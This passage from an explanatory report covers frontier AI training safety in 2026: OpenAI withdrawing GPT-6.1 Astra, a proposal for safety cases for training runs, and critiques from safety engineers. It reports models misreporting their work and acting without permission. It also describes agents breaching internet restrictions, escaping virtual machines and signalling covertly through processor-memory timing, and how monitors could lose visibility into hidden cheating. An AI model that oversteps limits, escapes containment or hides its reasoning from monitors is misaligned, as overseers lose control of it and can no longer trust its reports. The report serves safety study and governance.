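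OpenAI decided differently on the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi quotes a *Wall Street Journal* interview with OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the model had got worse both at being honest about what it had and hadn't done and at staying within its limits, as it sometimes went ahead without permission or used outside tools when that might be unsafe. Testing for these faults resembles dependability testing, because they can occur with no attacker present. OpenAI hoped to train the same underlying model further and use it in later releases.

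This decision shows that a late test can stop a release. But the comparison with GPT-6 Astra is a relative standard, like the one used for railways. It is only as good as the older model, which had been in use for less than a month.

Containment failed again in September, less than a month after OpenAI restarted the large run, when an agent in training got through a gap in the internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and restarted it on 1 October without a live internet connection, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. The models now practise on stored copies of web pages. When OpenAI had agents attack the new arrangement, they escaped from some of the virtual machines meant to isolate them. They also found a way to signal to each other by changing what was in a processor's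 short-term memory and timing how long it took to load. OpenAI fixed the flaws in the virtual machines and began monitoring for attempts to collaborate.

### A safety case for a training run

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to write structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. The proposal doesn't cover deployment. Unlike most safety cases, it concerns a system that nobody outside the company is using yet.

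The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes three groups of measures:

- *Alignment training.* Developers check the training tasks for ways to cheat and penalise models that use them. They track how often a model realises that someone is testing it, and set a level at which the run must stop.
- *Containment.* They attack the test environment with versions of the model from partway through training, after a separate safety analysis, and close the gaps they find.
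- *Monitoring.* They watch for unauthorised actions as they happen and keep records that neither agents nor staff can alter.

One recommendation is to hide the model's written reasoning from automated graders. If a grader penalised a model for writing that it planned to cheat, the model might learn to cheat without writing it down, and monitors would lose one of their best warning signs.

According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, several senior managers would review the documentation, and each could veto the training run. The managers responsible for a run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, the run would pause automatically, reducing the delay in the August system. Developers would also need to trace where they had used a misaligned model's output, because the model could pass on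 its faults by generating training data or grading another model.

Giving several reviewers a veto is better than giving it to one, but they would all work for the same company and read the same evidence. If that evidence omitted a connection to the internet, they could all approve the run. An outside audit at AAL-2 would help, because the auditors would check the safety case against records and interviews.

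By November, OpenAI had extended the idea of stages beyond training. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research in isolated environments, use by employees, and release to outsiders. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it doesn't yet know how the model will behave. As the model gets wider access, OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment and on controls in the surrounding system. This is like moving the delivery vehicle from a fenced depot to the street, except that the developer runs the reviews itself.

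### Objections from safety engineers

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (AI Now Institute, April 2025), which is mainly about military AI, Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI developers of "safety revisionism". They argue that developers have borrowed terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" from safety engineering but given them weaker meanings. Developers can then appear to comply with established standards without providing the same evidence.

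Their main objection concerns who decides how much risk is acceptable. They follow the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr, who held that in a democracy, engineers should measure the risk and society should decide whether to accept it. Starr recommended that nuclear power cause no more than about one death per 10,000 people per year, roughly the risk of everyday life, and proposed a design target 10,000 times lower. In a country of 300 million people, the limit would allow 30,000 deaths a year and the design target would allow three. People can debate whether such numbers are right, but they can't do the same for the Critical threshold because it doesn't include a number.

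Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), from safety engineering and law at the University of York, are more sympathetic to the idea of safety cases for frontier AI but want to rebuild its foundations. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* ties a safety case to the context in which a developer deploys the system. Its case study concerns a model that might hide its real aims and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Context matters a great deal in such a case because good evidence that a model is honest doesn't show which tools it can reach, who supervises it or what will limit the damage if the evidence is wrong.

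Supporters of frontier safety cases have a partial answer. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), which predates both critiques, applies the method to decisions about developing a model as well as deploying it. Under its approach, the developer explains why the system is safe enough. The paper doesn't cover companies that build products on the model, so the delivery company would still need to assess its own chatbot. An assessment that waited for a fixed use would have come too late for the Hugging Face break-in, which happened before the unreleased model had any customers. OpenAI concedes part of the criticism, calling safety cases an "aspirational north star" and saying that new abilities emerge too unpredictably for the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

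That concession may go further than necessary. A developer can't list everything customers will do with a model, but it knows a great deal about its own training site, such as which computers the agents run on and what those computers connect to. Engineers could do a conventional hazard analysis of the site, with "an agent reaches the internet" as one of the failure conditions. They could then work out how much isolation the site needs and test that isolation, as they would for a guard on a vehicle. This wouldn't assure the model itself, but the break-ins of 2026 were partly failures of the system around it.

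Better documents also depend on people who will act on them, and managers are unlikely to use a veto if doing so would end their careers. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October 2026 and wrote that the companies aren't nearly careful enough. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi quotes his view that the remedy has to include the companies' culture as well as rules and laws.

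The industry has started to propose common limits. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report from December, describes a proposal by OpenAI's chief executive and president for shared capability limits. A company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its model crossed each limit. For the lowest limit, it would mainly have to show that people could still monitor the model. The two executives say society should decide how far AI may surpass human intelligence, which partly meets Khlaaf and Myers West's objection, but they do not say how anyone would enforce the limits.

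OpenAI suggests basing the limits on *perplexity*, combined with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probability pᵢ to the i-th word (or part of a word) that actually comes next, its perplexity over N words is

exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1 in 10 has a perplexity of 10, and a better model has a lower perplexity. Developers can calculate perplexity without letting the model act, which avoids the danger of a live cyber test. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published figures for its own models, but it calculated them with internal code, so outsiders can't check them.
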